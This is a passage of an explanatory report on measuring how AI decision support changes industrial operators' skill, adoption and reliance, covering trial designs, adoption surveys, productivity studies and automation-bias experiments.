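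The global effect can also change because the work has changed. Suppose the AI helped first-time users find 9 more defects per 100 in week 1 but only 6 more in week 12, because unassisted inspectors had improved and were missing fewer defects. If long-time users had gained 4 points from experience with the AI, the global effect in week 12 would be 10, only 1 point higher than in week 1. A manager might conclude from that small rise that little had changed.

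### Staggering the end as well as the start

No inspector can have all four histories at once, so a trial has to assign them to different people at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", which staggers both the date when people get the AI and the date when they lose it. With four periods, it has eight groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
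| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the skilling effect is the difference between the group that has just lost the AI and the two groups that have not yet had it. The habituation effect is the difference between the two groups that have had it throughout and the group that has just started. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas don't use the later results of the group that stopped in period 2, but those results are useful too. If that group's performance recovers by period 4, the earlier drop may have been partly disorientation, or the skill may come back quickly with practice.

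A company that introduces AI to one crew after another is already following something like the first four rows. If it randomizes the order, it is running an ordinary stepped wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the AI. Until the last crew starts, the company can compare new users with long-time users and with crews that are still waiting. But every crew that gets the AI keeps it, so no crew has the history *Y*(1,0), and the company can't measure the skilling effect from normal work, however much data it collects.

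The usual analysis can go wrong even for the other three effects, because researchers have traditionally assumed that a treatment works at once and that its effect then stays constant, which rules out habituation. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) used simulations to show that this assumption can cause serious errors when the effect depends on how long people have been exposed. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) explains that this happens because the single estimate is a weighted average of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on, with weights that aren't necessarily equal. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, describe better targets, such as the average effect over a chosen length of use or the effect at one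 point. For a stage gate, the effect after a stated number of weeks is probably more useful.

### What most trials measure instead

Few researchers look for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, of people making decisions with algorithmic help. Participants in every trial used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted after its removal. Only two used a stepped-wedge design. The median participant made 28 decisions, which a castings inspector might make in the first couple of hours of a shift. An AI tool screened the papers and extracted the data, which one person corrected, so the counts are approximate, but the share of trials that looked for such changes is unlikely to be close to half.

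The most common design, used in 124 of the trials, assigned each person to have the algorithm either throughout or not at all. It estimates the global effect well and needs fewer people than a double wedge. However, it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, and it doesn't measure skilling.

Another 52 trials randomized each decision. In the factory, the AI's marks would appear on a random half of the castings. Everyone is then a half-time user, so the trial can't show what full-time use does. Wang and Baiocchi worked out the resulting error for three simple models of how people adapt, assuming no skilling effect. To see the sizes, suppose that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and that full exposure can change how often inspectors follow it by up to 20 percentage points. In a long trial, their formulas give these errors:

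- If inspectors develop automation bias and follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, the trial understates its benefit by 8 percentage points of correct decisions.
- If they develop alert fatigue and follow it less after each mistake, the trial overstates the benefit by 0.8 points. The error is small because an AI that is right 90 percent of the time causes little fatigue.
- If they gradually achieve calibrated reliance, following right advice more often and wrong advice less, the trial understates the benefit by 10 points.

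In the model, growing automation bias produces a positive habituation effect, because the AI is usually right and inspectors who follow it without thinking make more correct decisions. The +4 in the castings example could therefore come from inspectors who have learned the AI's weaknesses or from inspectors who have stopped checking it. Testing inspectors with deliberately wrong marks, like the wrong advice in the stage-gate tests, would distinguish the two.

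Randomizing each decision could also hide deskilling. If the habituation and skilling effects both grew in proportion to use, half-time users in the factory would find about 88 defects with the AI and 77 without it. The estimated benefit would be 11, close to the true 10, because two errors nearly cancel, and the estimate would not show that the inspectors' own skill was falling.

### Too few operators

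The double wedge suits a hospital network with hundreds of doctors, but a plant can rarely use it. The design needs at least two people for every period, and more for the most reliable allocation, so a 12-week trial with weekly steps needs at least 24 inspectors, with only one in each group. Precise estimates require far more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision only when the trial had more than about 175 people if past exposure had a strong influence, or more than about 3,700 if its influence was weak.

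In the distillation example, two of the five crews received advice before the other three. There are only ten ways to choose two crews out of five, so even if the advice had no effect, the two early crews would be the two best performers one time in ten by luck. Comparing the crews' averages therefore cannot meet the usual 1-in-20 threshold for statistical significance, however large the difference.

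Recording more decisions by the same crews doesn't make up for having too few crews. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which high-school mathematics classes practiced with a chatbot, with a more restrained AI tutor or with neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137, but on an exam without AI a few minutes later, its users scored 0.054 lower than the comparison classes. This drop was statistically significant in the standard analysis. However, the 2,848 student sessions came from only 44 classrooms, and the experiment had assigned whole classrooms to each condition. After a correction for the small number of classrooms, the plausible range ran from a drop of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. The chatbot may still have done harm, but 44 classrooms were too few to establish it, and most plants have far fewer crews than that.

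### Shared knowledge, updates and safety

Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that one person's use of the AI doesn't affect anyone else's decisions, but operators talk to each other, and good managers encourage it. If assisted inspectors tell their unassisted colleagues at shift change where the AI keeps finding cracks, the unassisted group improves and the AI's benefit looks smaller than it is. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites in such cases. The four-period design would then need at least eight comparable sites, which few companies have.

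The method also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, but vendors update their models. Changes due to learning depend on how long each crew has used the system, while changes due to an update reach every crew on the same date. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) shows that an analysis built for one kind of change can give badly misleading answers when the other kind is present, and can even report harm where there was benefit. A plant is likely to have both kinds. The simplest remedy is to keep the same version of the model between gates. If a fix can't wait, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases, which at least shows how much the AI itself has changed.

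If a new training program starts on the same day as the AI, the effects of the two are also hard to separate. A company could train some crews earlier, but each additional combination of training and AI timing leaves fewer crews for each comparison.

Taking the AI away can also cause harm. In the factory, long-time users miss 16 more defects per 100 when they lose it. An inspector in this group who normally sees 50 defective castings a week would let eight more through each week. In a refinery, removing the AI might lead to a compressor trip. The company most needs results from the operators whose skill has declined most, but they are also the least safe to leave without the AI.

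### Tests a plant can run

A company can avoid much of this danger by removing the AI in a test instead of on the live process. Gan and Gan propose baseline and repeat tests like those in the distillation example, but they would introduce the tool to teams in random order. Where real errors are too rare, the testers plant known ones.

With such a test, two groups are enough to estimate all four effects. Suppose in week 12 half the inspectors have used the AI since the start and half are waiting for it. Everyone examines one set of castings without the AI, then an equally difficult set with it. The waiting inspectors provide *Y*(0,0) and *Y*(0,1), and the long-time users provide *Y*(1,0) and *Y*(1,1). Both groups take the two halves in the same order, so tiredness should affect them equally when they are compared to estimate skilling and habituation. The estimate of the immediate effect is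 less reliable because it compares the first half of the test with the second.

The test has to include sound castings as well as defective ones. Suppose the waiting inspectors find 80 percent of defects and wrongly reject 5 percent of sound parts, while the long-time users find 74 percent and wrongly reject 3 percent. The long-time users seem to have lost skill, but they may only have become more reluctant to reject anything. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of the ability to tell the two apart:

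*d′* = *z*(share of defects found) − *z*(share of sound parts rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Both groups score about 2.5, so they are equally good at telling sound parts from defective ones. The factory would still ship more defects, but the remedy would be to change the threshold for rejecting parts, not to train operators to find cracks.

This problem arose in an experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed. Some medical students were told after each AI-assisted decision whether they and the AI were right. Later, without the AI, they got 55.8 percent of one difficult type of case right, compared with 48.0 percent for students who had received only the AI's advice. But the right answer to all of those difficult cases was "positive", and on the other cases the students given feedback did slightly worse than the advice-only group,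 at 74.2 percent against 78.3 percent. They may have learned to recognize the difficult cases, or they may just have become more likely to answer "positive".

The tests also have to be fairly large. Reliably telling 80 percent from 74 percent takes about 770 defective parts per group by the usual statistical standards, and more after allowing for differences between inspectors. Ten inspectors would each need to examine nearly 80 defective parts, plus a larger number of sound ones. That is feasible for castings but much harder for simulated plant upsets that take 40 minutes each, so control room tests will probably detect only large losses of skill unless results from several sites are combined.

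A single average may also hide who is most affected. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied workers who marked faces in video, a job quite similar to visual inspection. Working with a cautious AI that missed more faces harmed their later performance, mostly among veteran workers. The AI is now old, but the finding is a good reason to report results separately for experienced and new inspectors.

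Parts of heavy industry already test operators regularly. Gan and Gan note that licensed reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed. A company in such an industry could extend its existing schedule with exercises in which the AI is switched off.

Operators know when they are being tested in a simulator, and they may be more alert there than on an ordinary night shift. A simulator test can therefore show whether they are still able to diagnose a fault unaided, but it is less likely to show whether they have stopped looking for one. To find that out, a company needs planned periods with the AI off on the real process. The AI can run in shadow mode while a second person watches its output and steps in if the operator misses something dangerous. The company should pick the dates at random from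 those it considers safe, since supervisors would otherwise tend to choose the easiest shifts. It will still learn little about rare upsets, because it will exclude start-ups and other risky conditions.

These periods also give operators practice, so they may reduce the loss they are meant to measure. The company should therefore record how much unaided work each operator does, which is easy to neglect. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

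## Adoption: from installation to regular use

Testing how an AI has changed operators makes sense only if they use it, and a company can't assume that they do. In the distillation example, operators ignored some of the AI's advice. Most surveys would probably count the company as an adopter even if the operators had ignored all of it.

### Four meanings of adoption

"Adoption" can mean that a company has bought a system, that operators have access to it, that they use it regularly, or that their use of it improves results. The distillation company might sign a contract in January and put the hourly proposal on every control-room screen in June. By September, 12 of the 20 operators might look at it on most shifts. The company would still need to find out whether they save steam by doing so.

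Regular use is hard to define because it depends on how many messages the AI produces. A set-point adviser makes 24 proposals a day, while months can pass between the steam-pressure dips that another system warns about. Operators at Port Arthur acted on two or more alerts, which would be frequent use if the system had issued three and rare use if it had issued fifty. The share of messages that operators open and consider is a more useful measure. Messages they consider and then reject should count, since an operator who checks a proposal and turns it down for a good reason is using the system as intended.

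### What the official figures count

Official surveys mostly measure whether a business or a worker uses AI at all, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. The table shows this for US manufacturing alone. Its figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares surveys, and *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of factories conducted with the Census Bureau.

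| Date | Who the survey counts | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Plants | AI in any of six functions, or any listed AI technology | 22.8% | McElheran and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Firms | AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks | about 5% | Allen |
| December 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 12% | Allen |
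| November 2025 | Workers | Any use of generative AI at work | about 40% | Allen |

The three figures for 2025 are calculated from the increases Allen reports. The Census Bureau reworded its biweekly business survey in November 2025, and the share of manufacturers counted as using AI rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent. Most of the rise presumably reflects the new question, which counts a factory as using AI if its sales team drafts advertisements with a chatbot, though some of it may be real growth.

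The 2021 share is higher than both later figures for firms, probably because plant managers went through a list of specific uses and because many plants belong to large companies, which use AI more. Even so, AI covered only about 8 percent of production at the average plant. The 40 percent figure for workers includes office staff, and most generative AI use at work is not decision support for running equipment. Across all sectors, 41 percent of workers had used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week.

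The share of all US businesses using AI continued to rise, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Manufacturing lags behind sectors such as finance. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) also found that companies using AI apply it mostly to sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent), while production is among the least common uses. Only about one business in ten answered their survey.

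The next figures may be hard to compare with these. Because of an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new question also gives computer vision for quality control as an example, so some factories may report a system they had not thought to report before.

Among EU companies with at least ten employees, the share using any AI technology for any purpose rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). The report places manufacturing around the middle of the sectors. Its companion page, *How EU manufacturers use AI*, reports that only 26.2 percent of manufacturers with AI used it in production in 2024, slightly fewer than used it for marketing and sales. If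 manufacturers adopted AI at about the average EU rate that year, fewer than 4 in 100 used it in production.

Germany's figure for 2026 suggests further growth. Deutschlandfunk's *Jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37 percent of companies there with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The figure again covers all sectors.

None of these surveys shows whether the people who would benefit from a system are using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes companies where workers use AI without the company having formally adopted it, and others that have adopted it but whose workers don't use it in their tasks. Using AI does not guarantee results either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in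 ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

### Losses first, gains later

Companies in Europe that use AI tend to be more productive, and the link is clearest for image recognition and process automation (Colajanni, 2026, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres). But productive companies can also afford more AI, so the correlation doesn't establish that AI made them productive.

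McElheran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They added questions about AI to a mandatory 2021 survey of US plants, which 68 percent answered. Managers reported whether their plant used AI in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, and whether it used particular technologies, such as machine vision. Testing or piloting a technology did not count as use. The economists combined the answers into an index of AI use and linked it to data on output, staff, equipment and management at about 28,500 plants.

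In the simplest comparison, plants with more AI produced more. This advantage disappeared among plants of similar size in the same industry. When the economists also accounted for management, plant age and the value of the equipment, a plant with an AI index one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

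Plants might still differ in ways the survey missed, so the economists looked for an instrumental variable, something that changes how much AI a plant uses but affects productivity in no other way. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, which about 12 percent had. Plants without this barrier had an AI index 0.0827 standard deviations higher, and the logarithm of their labor productivity was 0.0639 lower. If the barrier matters only through AI use, dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of AI:

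−0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 ≈ −0.77 per standard deviation

The same method gives −0.587 for total factor productivity. Since *e*^−0.587 is about 0.56, this is a loss of roughly 44 percent.

A typical factory shouldn't expect a loss of that size. The estimate covers only marginal adopters, plants that used AI heavily only because their managers saw no lack of expertise. They made up about 3 percent of the sample. Plants that would have adopted AI anyway, probably including those with the most to gain, do not affect the estimate. The marginal adopters were also 60 percent less likely than the average plant to be highly digitized, so they may have had too little good data for the AI.

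The estimate is also fragile. Its 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 13 percent to one of about 65 percent, and dividing by 0.0827 multiplies any error by 12. If the plants without the barrier were 1 percent less productive for some unrelated reason, the true loss would be 37 percent instead of 44. As a check, the economists looked at single-plant companies and at job shops, which make small custom orders. In both groups the barrier made no clear difference to AI use, and none to productivity either. They would expect this result if their assumption is right, but it can't prove the assumption.

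The study suggests that the losses came partly from reorganizing production. AI use led the marginal adopters to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. The economists call the overall pattern a J-curve, in which performance first drops and then rises above its starting point.

Their evidence for the rise comes from a second dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Between 2012 and 2017, each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2 percent lower value added, after allowing for labor and capital. From 2017 to 2021, the early adopters that stayed in business grew faster than other firms. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew 0.8 percent more, revenue 0.5 percent more and labor productivity 0.3 percent more. Younger firms gained the most.

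This supports the shape of the curve, but 0.3 percent is small compared with an earlier loss of 2 percent, even allowing for the different measures of productivity. The average early adopter may not have made up its losses by 2021. The economists don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they couldn't date the turning point. They also think their growth estimates are probably somewhat too high, because better firms may have been more likely to adopt AI.

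### What older plants gave up

Plants more than 25 years old had much larger losses than younger ones. At the older plants, AI use also led to a sharp decline in structured management practices, such as setting production targets that everyone knows and regularly reviewing performance figures. The decline was clearest in practices that involve the shop floor, namely reviews by non-managers and workers' awareness of targets.

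McElheran and colleagues combined the size of this decline, 0.83 standard deviations, with an earlier estimate of how much such practices contribute to productivity. They calculated a productivity loss of 32 percent, about half of the 68 percent they estimated for older plants. That share may be too high, because percentage losses multiply rather than add. On the logarithmic scale, where losses do add, the practices account for about 0.40 of a total of 1.13, or roughly a third. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also put the share at about one-third. Either way, the calculation assumes that the practices matter as much in these plants as they did where other researchers measured them.

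Operators can notice a drifting valve or a noisy bearing before the problem appears in the data, and a shift meeting gives them a chance to report it. A company might drop the meeting because the AI monitors the data, and lose those reports. In a staged introduction, the company could keep the meeting until it has checked that nothing useful would be lost.

The J-curve also affects how a company should set its stage gates. A gate that requires higher output within three months could end a project that would have succeeded later. But a manager can blame any bad result on the curve's early dip, so the company should decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept and for how long.

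The study doesn't show whether introducing AI in stages makes the initial loss smaller, because it has no data on how plants introduced AI, whether they trained anyone or what happened to individual workers. One result relevant to site-by-site rollouts is that, among plants without AI, those whose companies used AI elsewhere had about 40 percent higher labor productivity, as estimated by the instrumental-variable method. Lessons from the plants with AI may have helped the others, but the companies may also have moved work between plants.

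All of this evidence concerns AI installed by 2021, before ChatGPT. The technology has improved since then and companies know more about how to install it, so losses today may be smaller.

### Being seen to rely on AI

When the 2021 survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed AI use, 43 percent named cost and 28 percent the lack of a suitable application, but only 9 percent named employees' attitudes. These answers mostly explain why a plant doesn't install AI. Operators who already have it on their screens may leave it unused for other reasons, including a lack of trust and worry about what other people will think.

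Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this worry in a field experiment. He hired 450 freelance workers in the United States online through Upwork to sort images into categories. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They earned $10, and the 30 percent rated best by an HR specialist would be invited to repeat the job for $20. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers chosen at random, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

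Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. They also didn't become better at choosing when to switch, so they followed good advice less often.

The workers did this even though Almog had told them the specialist would judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. They still did it when told that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform. When Almog let workers choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback, the share choosing confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their AI use. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

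Their fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate one another and tied each rater's pay to the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. On average, raters marked a colleague down slightly more for following three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

Sorting images is fairly similar to visual inspection, but Almog's workers were strangers doing a half-hour job. Operators work for years with the same people, who have other ways to judge their competence. That might weaken the effect, or make a reputation for needing the AI more damaging. In a plant where managers are pushing AI, operators might even follow it more when someone is watching.

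This makes reliance harder to measure. AI decision support can record every acceptance and rejection, and a company needs those records to find out whether operators are using the system well. But if supervisors see each operator's acceptance rate, some operators may change their behavior to look independent or cooperative. The company could try a remedy that Almog didn't test, which is to show supervisors only crew averages and keep individual records out of performance reviews, but still use those records to investigate incidents.

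### Involving workers

A system can also threaten an operator's standing by taking over work that made the operator valuable. In WIRKsam, a German project that develops AI for workplaces, a planned system would recommend machine settings for producing a medical textile for implants. To do this, it would capture experience that workers find hard to put into words. Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *Look: AI at Work!*, suggest that the specialist who sets the machine might feel less competent, or might feel valued as the source of the AI's knowledge. They raise this as a research question and measured neither effect.

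The project covered twelve applications, including inspecting metal filter meshes for cars and adjusting weekly production plans. Schiffer and colleagues report that companies often underestimated the work of providing good training data, and that projects moved faster when a company understood the methods it was using. They recommend involving workers from the start so that workers accept the system and understand its limits. They base this advice on their experience building such systems, but they did not compare projects that involved workers early with projects that didn't.

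Workers' accounts suggest that many companies introduce AI badly. Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2026), in *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them*, describe seven weeks of video diaries by 85 frontline workers from six industries in Australia, Britain and the United States. More than three-quarters were dissatisfied with their training, and many distrusted both the tools and the companies introducing them. One worker said it was not always clear which decisions people were still responsible for, or when they should step in. This uncertainty would make it risky either to follow the AI or to overrule it.

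Four employees of Accenture, a consulting firm with a supply chain and engineering business, wrote the article. The diary study is internal and unpublished, and the article doesn't explain how Accenture chose the workers. The workers' dissatisfaction is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that they used AI less as a result.

The workers also worried that using AI more would make them more likely to lose their jobs. In a separate Accenture survey of 552 factory leaders, 46 percent called employees' fear of job loss a serious concern. The fear has some basis, since McElheran and colleagues found a short-term fall in employment at the marginal adopters. But employees were more optimistic than executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase. If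 a company plans to cut jobs, involving workers may therefore worry them more, because they learn about the plan.

### Does training or involvement raise use?

Countryman and colleagues give one example in which involving operators seemed to work. At a food-processing plant that wasted almost twice the industry average, operators helped develop a dashboard that recommended when to adjust the line, and they trained on it during production. Within weeks, waste fell and more operators accepted the system. But the operators got a useful tool, a say in its design and training on the line at about the same time. Countryman and colleagues mention no comparison group, so any of the three could explain the improvement, as could the attention of managers trying to reduce waste.

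Workplace experiments with AI may not show what people would do if they were only given the tool. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers often train participants on the tool and tell them to use it. The results then include the effects of both.

The practical case for training and involvement is still strong. Operators can't use a system they don't understand, and they know things about the equipment that its designers don't. But the diaries, the WIRKsam lessons and the factory leaders' opinions can't show how much either raises use, or whether the increase lasts after the project team leaves.

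A company with enough sites could test the effects of training and of a say in the design by installing the same system everywhere and choosing at random which sites get training, a say in the design, both or neither. It would then compare the share of messages that operators consider at each site after, say, one month and six months. Sites that missed out on either could get it afterward. Every site should get any training that operators need to use the system safely from the start, and the company should vary only what goes beyond that.

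## Operator trust and calibrated reliance

An operator who considers every message from an AI can still follow wrong ones and reject correct ones. The operator's trust in the system may not explain these errors, because operators' opinion of an AI may differ from what they do with its advice. A company that measures only opinion or only behaviour can easily misjudge the other.

### Trust and reliance

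*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is whether the operator follows, checks or rejects the system's advice. In Lee and See's account, operators' beliefs about a system shape their trust, and trust influences what they intend to do. Workload, self-confidence and time also affect what they actually do. Operators may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they have no time to set it up.

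With decision support, a lack of time can have the opposite effect, because following advice is often quicker than working out an alternative. Suppose an operator distrusts a steam-pressure model because it has given ten false warnings for every correct one. The model gives another warning during a busy shift, when the operator has no time to check the boilers. Cutting off a few steam users would cost $2,000 and a compressor trip would cost $200,000, so the operator follows the warning. If the cut reliably prevents a trip, this makes sense whenever the chance of a real dip is above 1 percent, and here it is about 9 percent. Someone reading the log would see an operator who relies on the AI, although the operator thinks it is usually wrong.

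An inspector who has worked with an AI for a year may trust it and still examine every brake casting herself before looking at the AI's marks, because a missed crack could kill someone. A survey would record high trust, but her decisions depend very little on the AI. Telling her that the AI is good, or telling the refinery operator that the steam model is poor, would change nothing, since they already think so.

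Two people who trust a system equally can also behave differently if their self-confidence differs. Lee and See report that operators lean toward manual control when they are confident in themselves and distrust the system, and toward automatic control when they doubt themselves and trust the system. In one driving study they cite, errors by a navigation aid reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. A veteran and a new operator might therefore react differently to the same bad forecast, even if they gave the AI the same rating beforehand.

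Operators who rely on a system too much may show complacency, which is too little checking, or automation bias, which means following wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A complacent operator may make no errors for months if the AI happens to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

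The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This takes more than the right overall level of trust. An inspector who knows that an AI is right 95 percent of the time, and trusts it accordingly, still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. Lee and See use "specificity" for how much trust varies with the function, the situation and the moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust a set-point adviser during steady running but not in the hour after the feed changes.

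### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose an AI judges 1,000 parts as sound or defective and gets 50 wrong. Two inspectors, Ana and Ben, each see all its verdicts and accept 960 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 940 | 910 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 20 | 50 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | **96%** | **96%** |
| Right verdicts rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 30 | 0 |
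| **Parts judged correctly** | **97%** | **91%** |

With only two possible verdicts, an inspector who rejects a wrong one gets the right answer. Ana accepts 940 correct verdicts and rejects 30 wrong ones, so she judges 970 parts correctly, while Ben judges 910 correctly. The AI alone would get 950 right, so Ana improves the result by 2 percentage points and Ben worsens it by 4. A manager who looks only at how often each inspector agrees with the AI can't tell them apart.

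Ben accepts every wrong verdict from the AI, but he also rejects 40 right ones, so his problem isn't simply too much trust. Urging him to trust the AI either more or less would probably correct one of these faults and worsen the other. His trainer needs to find out on which parts he overrules the AI, and why.

An inspector improves on the AI's accuracy only by overruling more wrong verdicts than right ones, which gets harder as the AI improves. An inspector who overrules 1 percent of the right verdicts adds about 10 errors per 1,000 parts. If the AI makes 50 errors in those 1,000 parts, the inspector has to catch about 10 of them to break even. If it makes only 10, the inspector has to catch them all. These counts treat every error alike, however. If a missed crack costs a hundred times as much as a scrapped part, the company may prefer an inspector who overrules many correct verdicts of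 "sound" in order to catch a few wrong ones.

Agreement can also be high when people don't rely on the advice. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students between December 2025 and April 2026. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Participants saw still images of two encounters in which ships risked colliding, first without help and then with the recommendation of a simulated assistant, which was always right. Their own assessments generally matched the correct ones, and therefore the assistant's, but most said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

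Participants were cautious about trusting the assistant. They tended to disagree that it was unreliable or deceptive, but gave neutral answers to statements that expressed trust in it. Average ratings were almost the same for a simple encounter and a crowded, ambiguous one, so participants may have been judging the assistant as a whole instead of situation by situation. Several worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and their stated attitudes don't show how they would act on the bridge.

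### How experience changes trust

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied trust and reliance using a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which makes demands similar to those of a control room. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until something failed, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then named the fault and, if the operator approved, carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis, operators could click on tank levels, flow meters and trend graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most faults. Meanwhile, operators had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

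In the larger of two experiments, 88 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand before they used the aid. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. Every student eventually received a wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half had also received one at the beginning. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

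| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 20 percent followed it, compared with 5 percent of those who had seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. But the comparison is based on only 11 errors. If one more student with an early failure had followed the aid, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

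The researchers also asked students to rate their trust on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. They analyzed the ratings of those who received 20 correct diagnoses. Among students who started without a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply to slightly below its initial level after the wrong diagnosis. Among those who started with a failure, trust dropped at once and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one error.

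Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported this experiment in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*, and explained the results by two feedback loops. When the aid is right, people trust it more and check it less, and they have no reason to change this until something goes wrong. A failure has the opposite effect, which is much stronger than the effect of a success.

Students who had started with a failure continued to check more than the others, even after their trust had mostly recovered. They opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and this difference lasted the whole session. Surveying only their trust near the end would have missed this effect on how they worked. The lasting effect is one reason to expose operators to failures deliberately during training.

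These students worked with the aid for two hours at most, whereas operators use such systems for years. The students also knew they were in an experiment, so operators on an ordinary night shift may well check less than 92 percent of what they need to check. The aid was also not a trained AI model. The direction of the effects probably carries over to a plant better than their size does.

### Looking without seeing

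The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had opened them, but 4 could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

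The other experiment, with 56 students, gave a similar result. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went through the readings at their normal pace.

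A company that logs whether operators open the right trends before accepting advice would count those 11 students as careful. It would learn more by recording how long operators look, or by occasionally asking them what a trend showed. Requiring operators to open certain screens might make the log less useful, since people can follow the rule without paying attention.

Warning all these students that the aid could be wrong was not enough either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, but the larger experiment suggests that experiencing a failure can at least reduce it.

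### A first stage that is too good or too poor

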